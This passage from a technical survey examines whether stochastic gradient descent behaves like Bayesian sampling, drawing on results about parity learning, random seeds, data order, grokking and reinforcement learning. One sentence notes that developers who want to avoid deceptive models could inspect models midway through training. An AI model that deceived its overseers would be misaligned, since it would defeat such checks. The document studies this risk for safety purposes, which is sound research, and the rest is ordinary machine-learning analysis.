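Hebbar and Hubinger also ask whether the inductive bias of training has a *closed form*, meaning a rule for judging which of two finished solutions training is more likely to produce, without replaying the training. A circuit prior is a simple example, since it only requires counting gates or connections. The rule may be more complicated, such as a gate count with a penalty for depth and a bonus for modular structure. Without a closed form, one would have to work out which circuits form in the first tenth of training, then which form in the next tenth given those, and so on.

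*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the minimum description length principle to derive a closed-form rule for which feature a network will rely on when several predict the label. Under this rule, a larger training set can justify a feature that takes more bits to describe but predicts better. Trained networks changed features at the data sizes the rule predicted, although they shifted gradually and the rule predicts an abrupt switch. A static measure can therefore predict a good deal about the outcome of training, at least in such controlled problems.

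### The argument from findability

The case against approximating a pure prior with SGD rests on four premises:

1. A pure prior ranks solutions by a property of the finished solution, such as its length, running time or number of gates.
2. SGD reaches a solution only if a usable path leads there from the starting weights, with a clear enough gradient along the way.
3. Features that the network learns early can remove the gradient for learning others.
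4. Solutions differ widely in how easily training reaches them, and these differences do not match the prior's ranking.

If all four hold, differences in how easily SGD finds functions can reverse the prior's ranking of them. Suppose a prior favours f over g by 20 bits, or about a million to one. If SGD finds g as often as its posterior probability implies, but finds f 2³⁰ times less often than f's posterior probability implies, the odds become about a thousand to one in favour of g.

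The first premise is true by definition. The second is most restrictive for computations with many serial stages. If a computation has five stages and the loss falls only when all five work, training does not favor building any one of them first.

*Gradient starvation*, an effect named in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), supports the third premise. With cross-entropy loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the network's probability for the correct label. With two classes, p starts at about one half. Once a single feature has raised p to 99%, the example contributes 50 times less to learning every feature, including those the network has not yet learned. The 2018 paper describes pictures of cats and dogs in which brightness also indicated the class. The network did not learn to use whiskers and body shapes, although they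 were still visible.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. A slight shift of the points made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate them, and the network did not use the vertical one.

Starvation may only delay the other features, since the gradient never falls exactly to zero. In logistic regression, for example, the features learned first affect only how long gradient descent takes to approach the widest-margin boundary. Whether a delay changes the final model depends on when training stops and whether it gets stuck at another solution first.

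### Variance and accessibility

SGD could be a Bayesian sampler even if its runs give different results, because an ideal sampler's runs would differ too. As *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* explains, an ideal sampler lands near each minimum of the loss with a probability proportional to the posterior weight around that minimum. Evidence against this view of SGD would be SGD landing more often near minima that are easy to reach than near minima that are harder to reach but occupy more volume in parameter space.

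Suppose only two solutions fit the training data. Measured by the prior, solution A fills 80% of the weight space that fits the data, and solution B fills 20%. The table compares an ideal sampler with two hypothetical versions of SGD.

| Method | Runs ending on A | Runs ending on B | Pairs of runs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian sampler | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| SGD, if 70% of starting weights lead to B | 30% | 70% | 42% |
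| SGD, if all starting weights lead to B | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The version that always ends on B has no variance, yet it departs farthest from the posterior. High variance is therefore compatible with exact Bayesian sampling, and a perfectly consistent process may ignore volume completely.

A few runs can reveal a large discrepancy if one knows the volumes. Suppose 20 runs of SGD reach A only six times. An ideal sampler would reach A six or fewer times in about two out of a million such experiments. In practice, however, nobody can measure the volumes for a large network.

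Another test is to change the order of the training examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of the individual examples, and the product is the same in any order. If a different order changes how often training reaches a given solution, SGD cannot be sampling from the same posterior in both cases. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points to *curriculum learning*, in which researchers control when the network sees which examples, as a case where order shapes training. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, reports that order alone can determine whether a network generalises. But he also argues that the effects of order cancel over many steps when the examples are shuffled, so a result for a carefully arranged order is weak evidence about ordinary SGD.

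### Parity as the hard case

The fourth premise requires solutions that a prior ranks highly and SGD cannot find, such as parity functions. A parity function labels an input 1 if a fixed, randomly chosen subset of its d bits contains an odd number of ones. When d is 30, a typical subset has 15 bits. A program for this function needs only a short loop and about 30 bits to record which inputs count, and a tree of 14 XOR gates computes it with depth four. Program length, running time and circuit size are therefore all small.

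Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of a subset of d input bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is wide enough to compute the parity of any subset. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

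The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A guess that has 14 of the 15 relevant bits right is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss, so this kind of partial progress doesn't lower the loss. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) makes the same point by noting that the label is uncorrelated with the parity of every smaller subset of the relevant bits.

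Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let ∇F_h be the gradient of the average loss when the target is h, and let G limit how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For a target drawn at random from the 2^d parities, and at any fixed setting of the weights,

Var(∇F_h) ≤ G² / 2^d.

The variance measures how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. With 30 bits, the gradient typically changes by at most G/32,768 from one target to another. With 100 bits, the change is below 10⁻¹⁵ G, far smaller than the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network can loosen it only by raising G.

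The difficulty comes from not knowing which bits matter. If all the bits count and the developer knows this, a suitable recurrent network can learn the function. When only some bits matter, the data still contain enough information to identify them, because each labelled example gives a linear equation in the unknown subset. A computer can solve a few dozen such equations almost instantly if the labels have no errors.

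SGD fails here because of optimisation. A low network prior was to blame for parity in the discrete network of ANDs and ORs, but it does not explain this failure either. With enough examples, the data rule out every function except the right one, so an ideal Bayesian sampler would return that function with certainty, provided its prior probability was above zero.

### When SGD does find the bits

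SGD does much better on *sparse* parities, in which only a small number k of the n bits matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, with two to four relevant bits. For every combination of network, batch size, distribution of starting weights and loss, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k.

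Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Two results suggest that training was not a random search, despite this pattern. None of a million trials succeeded soon after the start, as a lucky random search sometimes would. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar amounts of time even when they saw different batches, so the starting weights mattered more than the random choice of examples.

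They traced the success to a small signal in the gradient. Write each bit as −1 or +1, so that the parity is the product of the relevant bits. Take a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with a loss that rewards agreement between its output and the label. Apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of

label × xᵢ,

counted as zero on inputs where the unit is inactive. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ cancels its own factor in the label and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. When k is small, the shorter product correlates more strongly with whether the unit is active.

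With two relevant bits out of seven, the gradient has size 0.156 for the relevant weights and 0.031 for the others, so one step distinguishes them. With 101 bits, the gradient for a relevant weight is about 0.04 if two bits are relevant, but about 5 × 10⁻⁸ if ten are. Detecting the larger gradient above the sampling noise takes a few hundred examples, and detecting the smaller one takes hundreds of trillions. Barak and colleagues found that the weights move steadily towards the solution during the long period when the error hardly changes.

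Later work has examined the resources needed to use this signal. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture, proved under specific assumptions, that ordinary fully connected networks need at least on the order of n^(k−1) steps when k is two or more. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that greater width can make up for a less precise gradient. A single unit can identify the relevant bits from one gradient if the gradient is precise enough, whereas a network with on the order of n^(k−1) units tolerates much larger errors.

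These results support the fourth premise. Computing the parity of ten bits out of 101 takes only eight more XOR gates than computing the parity of two, but SGD needs vastly more computation to learn it. The results also complicate the link with closed forms. For parities, the number of relevant bits largely predicts how hard the function is to find, and that number is a property of the finished function. A closed-form rule could therefore account for this difficulty, although it would no longer be a pure circuit prior.

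Parity on its own shows only that SGD can fail to reach any solution. Ease of learning can override a prior's ranking only if an easier solution also fits the data. Suppose each input contains 201 additional bits, each independently matching the parity label 60% of the time. A majority vote of these bits is right on about 99.8% of inputs, so it will usually fit all of 100 training examples. The vote needs at least 200 two-input gates, while the parity of 15 bits needs 14, so a circuit prior favours the parity. But each additional bit gives SGD a clear gradient from the start, so SGD would almost certainly learn some version of the vote, after which little gradient would remain for learning anything else.

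### Can later training undo the path?

One reply to the argument is that the order of learning might not matter, because a phase change late in training could replace whatever the network learned first with a more efficient circuit. Grokking is the usual example. When Barak and colleagues trained networks with weight decay on small fixed sets of examples, the networks first fitted the labels without generalising and learned the parity only much later.

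In theory, noise could also make the result of training independent of the path taken, as in Langevin dynamics. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states conditions under which SGD with small steps converges to the posterior at some temperature from any starting weights, if training runs long enough to explore the whole space.

Measurements by Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that some networks are far from this. In three image classifiers, the distance the weights travelled late in training grew as the number of steps to the power 0.004 or less, so ten times as many steps would increase it by less than 1%. The exponents were higher in three small language models, between 0.32 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for ordinary random motion.

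*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network in which SGD can remain at a solution that the posterior no longer favors. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then reconstructs the inputs. Its weights tend to form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six, with a lower loss but a higher learning coefficient. The posterior shifts from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 training examples. SGD also jumped suddenly between polygons, but the researchers never saw it jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, even with 1,000 examples. They note that this jump may happen with a low probability per step.

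Chen and colleagues conjecture that the jumps SGD makes correspond to shifts in the posterior, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends this idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. A shift in the posterior need not produce a jump in SGD, because a high barrier may separate the two solutions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related effect in a simplified model, where a solution can remain a local minimum after a change in the strength of a penalty on the weights has made another solution better overall. An optimiser that follows the local minimum then stays in it, so its position depends on its history. Phase changes can therefore erase early structure, but the existence of a better solution does not guarantee that a phase change will occur.

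### Are there always paths?

A second reply is that a space with millions of dimensions contains so many low-loss paths that some route to a better solution always exists. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove a version of this for *tree tensor networks*, which arrange small adjustable tables in a tree so that each table combines the outputs of those below it. A tree of n − 1 tables can compute the parity of n bits. If the network can compute a target but its current weights do not, a continuous path leads from those weights to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

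But such a path may be useless to gradient descent. The researchers examined a point that they describe as halfway to learning parity, where every table entry is one half. Within a small distance r of that point, the loss can fall by at most

C · r^(n/2 + 1),

where C is a constant. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so halving the distance reduces the greatest possible improvement by a factor of more than eight billion. The surface is so flat that the gradient gives almost no direction. Tree tensor networks are not ordinary neural networks, and the bound concerns a single point, but the result separates the existence of a path from its usability. The second premise requires a usable path, so abundance alone does not answer it.

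### Making solutions easier to find

The most practical reply is that path dependence varies between training methods, so developers can design for more or less of it. A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued for assessing particular training processes instead of asking whether machine learning as a whole is path-dependent. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model's actions affect the data it trains on next, so early behavior can reinforce itself. Ordinary training on a fixed collection of text lacks this feedback.

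Parity becomes easier to learn when the training method changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Training on the final answer alone was much slower than training that also used labels for the individual slopes, and it made no visible progress when there were many images. The slower method ran for 20,000 steps and the other for 2,500. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* uses a similar idea. Revealing one relevant bit turns a parity of three unknown bits into a parity of two, which lowers the conjectured number of steps from about n² to about n. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) instead changes the gradient step and tests this on sparse parities.

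The starting weights can determine whether SGD finds a solution. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) noted that a weak gradient signal does not prove that SGD must fail on parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) showed that SGD with small batches can learn parities in polynomial time from specially constructed starting weights that do not depend on the target. Whether a solution can be found therefore depends on the whole training method, including the architecture, starting weights, data and optimiser.

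This reply shows that developers can make a chosen solution easier to reach. Approximating a pure prior is a much stronger requirement, because SGD's probability of finding any function that fits the data would have to be proportional to that function's prior weight, even for functions the developers have never thought of. Extra labels for intermediate steps favour the solution that uses those steps, whatever its rank under the prior.

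However, a developer who mainly wants to avoid deceptive models may not need a pure prior. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that if early structure persists, the developer can check the model halfway through training for signs of how the final model will behave, and can intervene early with lasting effects. But a laboratory that wanted the same result would have to copy the training procedure closely.

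## How path-dependent training has been found to be

Researchers test for path dependence by changing one thing about training, such as the random seed, a single weight or the order of the data, and comparing the resulting models. Most of the language models in these experiments are small, because each comparison needs several complete training runs.

### Different random seeds

Variance across runs is the easiest aspect of path dependence to measure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's seed determined its starting weights and how the software packed the text into batches.

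On multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four equally popular answers, an agreement of 0.5 means two models choose the same one 62.5% of the time. Two of the 50 runs, both of the largest size, were outliers with sudden spikes in the loss and poor final accuracy.

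Models drawn by an ideal posterior sampler would also disagree with each other, so moderate agreement is compatible with Bayesian sampling. The outliers are harder to explain this way. Over the 300 billion training tokens, raising the loss by 0.01 bits per token lowers a model's likelihood by a factor of 2^(3 billion). If the outliers' final loss was higher by at least that much, a sampler would almost never return them unless they filled a vastly larger volume of weight space.

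*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of these seeds throughout training. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they learned how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, when they began to use context, although every run kept improving. Afterwards, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of frequent tokens converged most, while predictions of rare ones differed more at the end than at the start. Variance between seeds may therefore shrink as models grow, at least for frequent tokens.

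A small check on a larger model is consistent with this. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. Scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points.

Models with similar scores on standard tests can generalise differently. McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2019 by *fine-tuning* copies of the language model BERT, or training them further on a specific task. The copies' scores were similar on the standard test but varied on a test of syntactic generalisation. In 2022, Juneja and colleagues found that such models fall into separate clusters of the loss landscape.

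The clusters are easy to see with many more seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to turn statements into questions. Two rules fitted the training questions equally well. One moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other, simpler rule uses word order alone. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the English rule gives a question that begins with "Will", while a rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Can". The networks also trained on other sentences, whose structures favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the English rule, most of 80 six-layer networks scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the rules, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

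An ideal sampler could also divide its draws between two rules that fit equally well. But a minority rule is likely to appear among 80 runs only if its probability is at least about 1%, so the posterior odds between the rules could not be much more extreme than 100 to one. The runs split whether 10%, 90% or 100% of the other sentences favoured the English rule, and such large changes in the data could easily shift a sampler's odds by many orders of magnitude. The persistent split is therefore some evidence against exact sampling, though Zhao and colleagues did not measure the volume each rule occupies.

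Researchers also found clusters of runs when they started from a pretrained model. They randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times, and each time continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Runs in one cluster never learned the answer format and scored close to 0%, while runs in the other scored 25% or more. All runs of a model three times as large scored at about chance level or above. The overall training loss showed no such clusters, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed them.

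### One changed weight

A new seed changes many things at once. To isolate the effect of the weights, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) trained an image classifier up to a chosen step, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both networks on identical batches. They then measured the *loss barrier*, how far the training loss rises along the straight line in weight space between the two final networks. If the barrier is close to zero, both networks are in the same low-loss basin.

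Kwok and colleagues trained two copies of a 20-layer network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing one weight in one copy at the start of training was enough to send the copies to different basins. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any loss barrier between the copies. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, and the internal representations differed too, so the copies had probably learned different functions.

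These experiments measure sensitivity to small changes in the set-up. Their results are also consistent with stable clusters, except at the very start of training. Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly at first made training more stable, but even together these changes did not remove the early sensitivity.

Pretrained networks are far more stable, though longer pretraining does not always help. On two language tasks, a BERT model pretrained for two million steps had higher barriers after fine-tuning than versions pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps.

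Sensitivity to a single weight is compatible with Bayesian sampling, just as a die's fall depends on slight movements of the hand, yet each face comes up a sixth of the time. Training also settles into a basin early, which is more informative. Kwok and colleagues cite earlier work in which, after the first few passes through the data, copies of a network stayed in the same basin even when trained on different batches. Langevin dynamics reaches the posterior by crossing between basins many times, which these networks evidently did not do. If SGD selects basins in proportion to their posterior weight, it must do so mostly at the beginning of training. This is compatible with the explanation based on the size of basins of attraction, but not with the one based on long-run equilibrium.

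### The order of the data

The order of the examples does not affect the posterior, but it can affect gradient descent. Suppose that training takes one step on data set A and one on data set B, both with learning rate η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at the starting weights, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. To second order in η, the difference between the final weights for the two orders is

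θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Swapping two training steps has only a small effect because the terms proportional to the learning rate η cancel. With long blocks of similar data, many such differences can add up in the same direction, whereas shuffling tends to cancel them. *Commutator Memory* (2026) studies this order-specific component in language models with small steps and finds that a few output tokens account for most of its effect.

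In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether later training erases the effect of the order of earlier training. The two small networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other trained in the opposite order. Both then received the same batches of all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still gave different answers on about 3% of images. Their internal representations differed by 0.14 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.19 after 50,000 steps of training on the same batches.

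The representations showed no sign of converging, but the training order may not be the cause. Changing one weight can make two networks diverge, so two networks with the same training history and a tiny early difference might have ended up just as far apart. None of Mutlu's three controls (new output layers, rotated digits and another activation function) tests this possibility. Two draws from an ideal posterior sampler would also differ, so a departure from the posterior would require the two orders to lead to different distributions of final networks.

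Language models provide a clearer case. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model on different text in the last part of pretraining. Every copy then went through the same two stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trained it to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then raised the probability of answers evaluators had preferred, relative to answers they had rejected. The preference data favoured helpful answers, and as a side effect the models refused fewer harmful requests.

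Two of the copies received the same 500 million tokens of web text and the same 500 million tokens of text about safety, but in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points their refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests fell during DPO.

| Order in pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

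An ideal sampler would have produced the same distribution of models for both orders. The gaps of 10 to 19 points are much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, which was at most about 1.5 points. However, those seeds varied only the later stages, not the pretraining.

In the main experiment, one copy received only web text at the end of pretraining and another only safety text. After supervised fine-tuning, they scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and following instructions. Yet DPO lowered the first copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the second's by 24.0. Standard tests can therefore miss a difference in training history that affects how a model responds to the next stage. (The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm.)

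Hebbar and Hubinger were mainly concerned with structure that forms early and survives. Here the earlier safety text had largely lost its effect by the time of DPO, and the most recent text mattered most. The effect was also smaller when safety text made up a smaller share of the training data. The same 500 million tokens of safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points when they followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, by 3.0 points after 504 billion, and by about 0.5 points after four trillion.

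A model's activations also reflect how recently it was trained on something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in six stages, then averaged its activations on test prompts for each stage's material. The six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training.

Other effects of training order are less consistent. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared arranged and random orders of pretraining text in models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. An order based on verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question by about nine percentage points on average, but not in the largest model. Another, based on word frequency, lowered accuracy on one type of quantifier by about 14 points. These effects, which an ideal sampler would not show, appeared in only a few grammatical constructions.

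In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), the path is the sequence of values given to β, a training setting that limits how far DPO moves a model from its starting point. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then for 200 at 0.01. The second group ended with a lower average logic score over five seeds, −0.12 compared with +0.29. The paper calls this *hysteresis*, meaning that the result depends on earlier settings as well as the current one. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no group spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the effect of the path is hard to separate from that of extra training.

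Earlier training can also make later learning harder, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues called *ossification* in 2021, but it can help too. In the study with three billion parameters, brief initial training on artificial bracket sequences raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points for all three seeds. Training can thus be sensitive to early intervention even when ordinary runs hardly differ. Neither result is by itself evidence against Bayesian sampling, because extra data, whether misleading or helpful, would also change the posterior.

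### Circuits that form on schedule

Some learned circuits appear at similar points in training across many models. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whichever token came after it. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form after about 2.5 billion tokens of training, according to van der Wal and colleagues. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues saw several kinds of circuit all emerge between two and ten billion tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes attention heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. These heads appeared at similar times in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters.

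Van der Wal and colleagues also inferred stages of training from statistics of the weights. The timing of these stages shows how much seeds differ, which the comparisons between sizes don't measure. In the 160-million-parameter models, the third change of stage came at step 61,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 1,500 steps. In the 410-million-parameter models, the standard deviation was almost 21,000 steps, even without the two outliers. Regular timing in small models may therefore not extend to larger ones.

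Regular timing is evidence of low variance across runs, but circuits that form early in every run may still shape what the network learns later. We can't use an ideal sampler to predict when circuits form during an SGD run.

Grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising, is stronger evidence that early structure need not last. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) describes the network's internal states before and after the switch as distinct phases. In the theory's final phase, all the weights have specialised to the target. When a network makes this switch, its earlier memorised solution does not determine its final behaviour. But if training stops before the switch, the developer gets the memorising network.

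In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that learns steadily. They multiplied the starting weights by a constant and kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. Networks with large starting weights grokked, and those with small ones learned steadily. In *modular addition*, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, both kinds of network represented numbers as waves, with each hidden unit responding mostly to one frequency. In a second task, the networks classified simulated snapshots of a magnetic material as ordered or disordered, and both kinds relied on the material's energy.

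The two kinds of network nevertheless encoded these features differently. In modular addition, some steadily trained networks were much more compressible than grokked ones. When Manning-Coe and colleagues used stronger weight decay, they could remove 95% of a steadily trained network's weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The difference disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it did not occur in the magnetic task.

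Here the set-up affects how networks encode a solution more than what they do. Multiplying the starting weights changes the prior over weights, so an ideal sampler's networks might also encode the solution differently. The claim that SGD samples from a posterior over functions does not concern encodings, but they matter to anyone who hopes that training will find the smallest network for a given function.

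### When a model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on the results of its own answers or actions, so two runs that differ slightly may receive different data, which can make them differ more. The procedure then has no single training set S to condition on, so the posterior P_B(f|S) is not defined for the procedure as a whole.

A related ideal does exist for language models. Developers often penalise reinforcement learning for moving the model away from its starting point. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible model under this objective is

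π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

This has the form of a Bayesian posterior with the starting model as the prior, although it is a distribution over answers rather than functions. Suppose that one answer in a billion uses a method that earns a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and β is 0.04. Since e²⁵ is about 7 × 10¹⁰, the ideal model would use the method in almost 99% of its answers. But a training run that generates ten million answers has only a 1% chance of producing even one that uses the method. If an earlier stage of training had raised the method's probability to one in a million, the ideal model would be only slightly different, but the run would produce about ten such answers, and the model could learn from their reward.

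*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared models that had reached the same accuracy through either supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples or *on-policy distillation*, in which a teacher model guides a student model on text the student has produced. The two groups then responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning came before distillation, it could make a student much stronger but also cause the later distillation to damage it.

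Lu and colleagues also trained their two main copies by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy whose pretraining had ended with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy whose pretraining had ended with safety text. This shows that a model's training history can affect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. However, the two copies had seen different text, so an ideal sampler might have treated them differently too.

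*EvoLM* (2025) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning amplified patterns from pretraining until one kind of output dominated. A pattern that starts out only slightly more common than others can grow because the model produces it more often and so receives more rewards for it.
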